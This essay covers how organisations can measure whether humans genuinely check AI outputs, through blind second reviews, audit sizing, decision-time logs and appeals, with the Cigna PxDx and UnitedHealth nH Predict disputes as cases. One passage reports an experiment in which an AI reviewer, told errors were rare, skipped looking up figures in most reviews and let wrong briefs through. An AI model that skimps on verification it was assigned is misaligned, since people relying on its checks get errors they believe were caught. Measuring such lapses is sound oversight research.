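Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 decisions and make 30 overrides, all of them correct, which leaves 9,970 approvals. A second reviewer checks 500 of these at random and finds 5 errors, or 1%. If 1% of all approvals are wrong, the reviewers missed about 100 errors. They caught 30 of roughly 130 errors, so their detection rate is about 23%. The AI made those 130 errors in 10,000 decisions, so its error rate is about 1.3%.

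The estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors. The 95% interval for the share of wrong approvals is about 0.33% to 2.3%, which means the reviewers missed between 32 and 231 errors. Their detection rate could be from 11% to 48%, and that range accounts only for random variation in which approvals the second reviewer received.

| Approvals reviewed again | Errors found | Estimated detection rate | 95% range |
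|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 23% | 11% to 48% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 23% | 14% to 39% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 23% | 16% to 33% |

The overrides also need checking, but there are usually few enough to check them all. If 10 of the 30 overrides had been mistaken, the detection rate would be about 17%.

A reviewer who checks sensibly could still have a detection rate of 23%, which looks like rubber-stamping. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo models a reviewer who weighs checking time against the time lost to errors, as in *Queue & AI*, but with no backlog. Checking stops being worthwhile when the AI error rate falls below a threshold, which is the average time needed to find an error divided by the time saved by catching one. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it wastes 10 hours, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%. With a tool that is wrong 1.3% of the time, this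 reviewer would spend about two minutes on each output and catch about 35% of the errors. Lijo collected no data on people, so this calculation describes ideal reviewers rather than real ones.

### Keeping the second reviewer blind

The second reviewer should work from the original case file, without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the AI system's output. Someone who knows that a colleague has approved an output may expect it to be right and check it less carefully. Seeing the AI output exposes the second reviewer to the same automation bias as the first, which affected even very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

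An experiment by Lijo gives some idea of how much a reassuring description can affect a reviewer. An AI reviewer checked briefs drafted by another AI model, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up the correct value of any figure. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, no errors got through. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% as unverified only reduced this to 17.5%. The experiment tested a single AI model, with the costs of checking and of errors written into its instructions, but it is a reason to withhold the first decision from the second reviewer instead of just telling them to ignore it.

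The AI output can't be hidden from the second reviewer when it is what is being reviewed, such as a summary of a long document. The organisation can still hide whether the first reviewer approved it, but the sample must then include some overridden outputs, because a second reviewer who receives only approvals knows what the first decision was.

A blind reviewer can still miss errors. If the second reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the sample, the 5 found imply about 125 missed errors among all the approvals, and the first reviewers' estimated detection rate falls to 19%. The true rate may be lower still, because these errors have already got past one person and are probably harder than average to catch. Colleagues with the same training may also miss the same kinds of errors.

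Lijo points out that an audit that misses the same share of errors in both groups shrinks the apparent difference between them but cannot create one. An imperfect second review could therefore still reveal a real difference between day and night shifts. The comparison would be misleading if the second reviewer were better at spotting the kind of error that mostly occurs at night.

False alarms can distort the estimate more. A second reviewer who wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs will report about five errors in 500 approvals even if the first reviewers missed nothing. The organisation therefore needs a third person to examine every disagreement.

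### When experts disagree about the right answer

The third person should also work blind, without knowing which answer came from which reviewer. A third review settles cases in which one reviewer overlooked something. In other cases, competent people can read the same file and reach different conclusions, and deciding by majority vote would make the answer look more certain than it is.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on an auditing task that allows for this. The agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. It can answer yes, no, indeterminate because data are missing, or indeterminate because the case is medically ambiguous. Human second reviewers could be given the same four options.

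Suppose three of the five errors in the example are clear and two are ambiguous. Counting only the clear ones gives about 60 missed errors and a detection rate of 33%, compared with the original 23% when all five are counted. With sampling error, the range is 11% to 71%, so disagreement over two files makes the estimate much less precise. An organisation that drops ambiguous cases will make its reviewers look better. It should report both figures, or decide how to count such cases before the second review starts.

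### How large a clean audit has to be

Some organisations want to know only whether errors among approved outputs are rarer than some acceptable limit. Lijo uses the rule of three to calculate that the number of outputs they must check without finding an error is about 3 divided by the limit. That is 352 outputs for the 0.85% threshold above and 598 for a limit of 0.5%.

An audit that allows no errors is hard to pass even when the approvals are good. If only 0.1% of approvals are wrong, a fifth of the 0.5% limit, a sample of 598 will contain at least one error 45% of the time. An audit that allows one error needs about 950 approvals to support the same claim. The organisation should choose between these plans in advance, because extending the audit after finding an error gives it a second chance to pass.

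Lijo's own audit covered 140 AI-drafted briefs with no planted errors. A program compared their figures with the companies' filings and found no mistakes, which puts the error rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. Given the costs in that experiment, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. About 67 briefs without a mistake are enough to establish that the rate is below that threshold.

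Lijo calls the 2.1% bound generous because the 140 briefs came from only 20 sets of filings and so were not independent. With seven briefs per set and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent briefs, which raises the bound to 3.4%. If briefs from the same set were completely alike, there would be only 20 independent results and the bound would be 14%, above the 4.5% limit.

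In 20 of these cases, an AI reviewer also looked up every figure in the brief, yet its override rate was zero.

### Decision times and the Cigna case

Second reviews take a lot of work, but most logs already record when each decision was made. The best-known attempt to judge reviewers by their speed is ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). It reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

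Cigna's PxDx system checks the procedure on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for it. It sends mismatches to a company doctor, who can sign the denial. The matching is simple compared with current AI, but a doctor who signs is approving the system's output, as a reviewer in an approval queue does. Former employees told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. One former doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

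If the average of 1.2 seconds is right, at most 4% of claims could have had 30 seconds or more (1.2/30), even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. The number of decisions allows a similar check without time stamps. In a company spreadsheet that ProPublica viewed, one doctor had 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022. Even if that doctor had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, each claim would have had only about ten seconds.

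The time a proper review needs depends on the task. Airport officers often take about 11 seconds on an X-ray image and catch most planted threats. An organisation can find a realistic minimum for its own queue by timing careful reviewers on a few dozen cases. Decisions made in far less time can be too quick for a real check, as 1.2 seconds would be for reading a patient's file.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure and the idea that its doctors needed to read the file. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the figure inaccurate but gives no alternative. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other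 basic information on the claim. That would take less time than reading a medical record, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it in 1.2 seconds.

Fast approval also doesn't make a denial wrong. If the list is sound and the claim has the correct codes, a careful doctor would sign the same denial. The former Cigna executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but also that the system identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. Decision times can help show whether anyone checked a claim, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate.

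Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let some of the plaintiffs pursue two of their three claims. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and, as Courthouse News explains, doesn't decide the merits. On that assumption, the judge reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not oversee the algorithm. The judge also rejected Cigna's argument that its health plans let an algorithm decide as long as a medical director "pushes the button".

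The court settled one factual question in Cigna's favour, finding that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna provided evidence of this, and the plaintiffs offered none against it. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied the 1.2-second allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. Both sides had planned to seek a ruling on the merits only after the court decides on the class, so the 1.2-second figure is still an allegation.

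Long decision times are much weaker evidence of careful review than short ones are of rubber-stamping. The recorded time often runs from when a case appears on the screen until the reviewer clicks, so it includes phone calls, lunch and time when the file is left open in another window. The pull requests on GitHub waited hours for a review, but nobody was reading them for most of that time. Reviewers who know their employer monitors decision times can also wait before clicking.

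A record of what the reviewer opened is more useful. Lijo's software counted every figure that the AI reviewer looked up. In the tests with a 30% error rate, the reviewer corrected the error all 20 times that it looked up a line exposing it. It had not looked up such a line for any of the 16 errors it missed. A person can open a document without reading it, so this record can't prove a proper review either. But if a decision depends on a document that the reviewer never opened, the organisation knows the check didn't happen.

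### Appeals and the nH Predict dispute

An appeal is also a second review, and organisations usually record the result. But people choose whether to appeal, so appealed cases are not a random sample. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, made one such result well known.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, which predicts how many days of care a patient will need after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023), brought by the estates of two patients, alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors while knowing that it had a "90% error rate". It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage decisions, according to Kelly, in *News Briefs*.

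*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of insurers in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, explains that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It does not come from a check of all the tool's predictions. If both figures in the complaint are right, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviews the other 99,800 denials again, so the share of all denials that are wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if none were.

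The true figure depends on how much more likely people are to appeal when a denial is wrong. Each row below would produce the same 200 appeals and 180 reversals.

| Share of all denials that are wrong | Wrong denials that lead to an appeal | Correct denials that lead to an appeal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.022% | 81 |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% | 9 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 |

People with a strong case probably appeal more often, especially if their doctor helps them, so the share of denials that are wrong is probably below 90%. But for it to be as low as 10%, people would have to be 81 times as likely to appeal a wrong denial as a correct one. The appeals don't rule out such an extreme difference.

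The appeal rate is uncertain too. PBS News Hour also gives about 0.2%, but for more than 49 million denials by health insurers in 2021. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that people appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials by private Medicare plans in 2023, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. By those figures, at least about 10% of the denials were reversed. That minimum is far more informative than 0.18%, because more people appealed.

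The newsletter also cites federal figures on stays in skilled-nursing facilities, where about 95% of appealed denials were reversed overall, and 97% of those naviHealth had processed. If these figures are right, a very high reversal rate is normal for this type of care, not specific to naviHealth. Patients don't appeal when an insurer wrongly agrees to pay, so appeals are weak evidence for the newsletter's claim that the errors overwhelmingly lead to denials of necessary care.

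A reversal doesn't always mean the original decision was a mistake. Cigna says its doctors overturn denials when an appeal supplies information that establishes medical necessity, and the first reviewer may not have had that information. An unsuccessful appeal doesn't prove the decision was right either. In one case ProPublica describes, Cigna denied a patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, but an independent doctor later found the test had been necessary. If Cigna had counted only its internal appeals, it would have recorded the denial as correct.

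According to *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, the complaint argues that the reversals demonstrate both the tool's inaccuracy and a "lack of human review". They would not demonstrate a lack of review even if every patient appealed. Half of all denials would be wrong, and so reversed on appeal, if the tool were wrong half the time and nobody checked it. The same would happen if the tool were wrong 80% of the time and reviewers caught three-quarters of its errors without overriding any correct outputs.

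The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the tool's predictions. HEALTH CARE un-covered says that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. The ICO's draft guidance requires reviewers to have the authority to override. If staff risked their jobs by departing from the tool's predictions, they lacked that authority, however carefully they read each file.

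The court has not decided whether these allegations are true. A judge allowed part of the lawsuit to proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) describes a later order requiring UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, how the company oversees its use of AI, and whether it designed the tool to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused a request for information on employees' incentives to use the tool, which might have helped show how free they were to disagree with it. UnitedHealth was still contesting the case in September 2026, when it filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

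More appeals data would narrow the possible range only if many more people appealed. A blind second review of 500 randomly chosen unappealed denials would estimate the share that were wrong to within about five percentage points, not counting any mistakes by the second reviewers.
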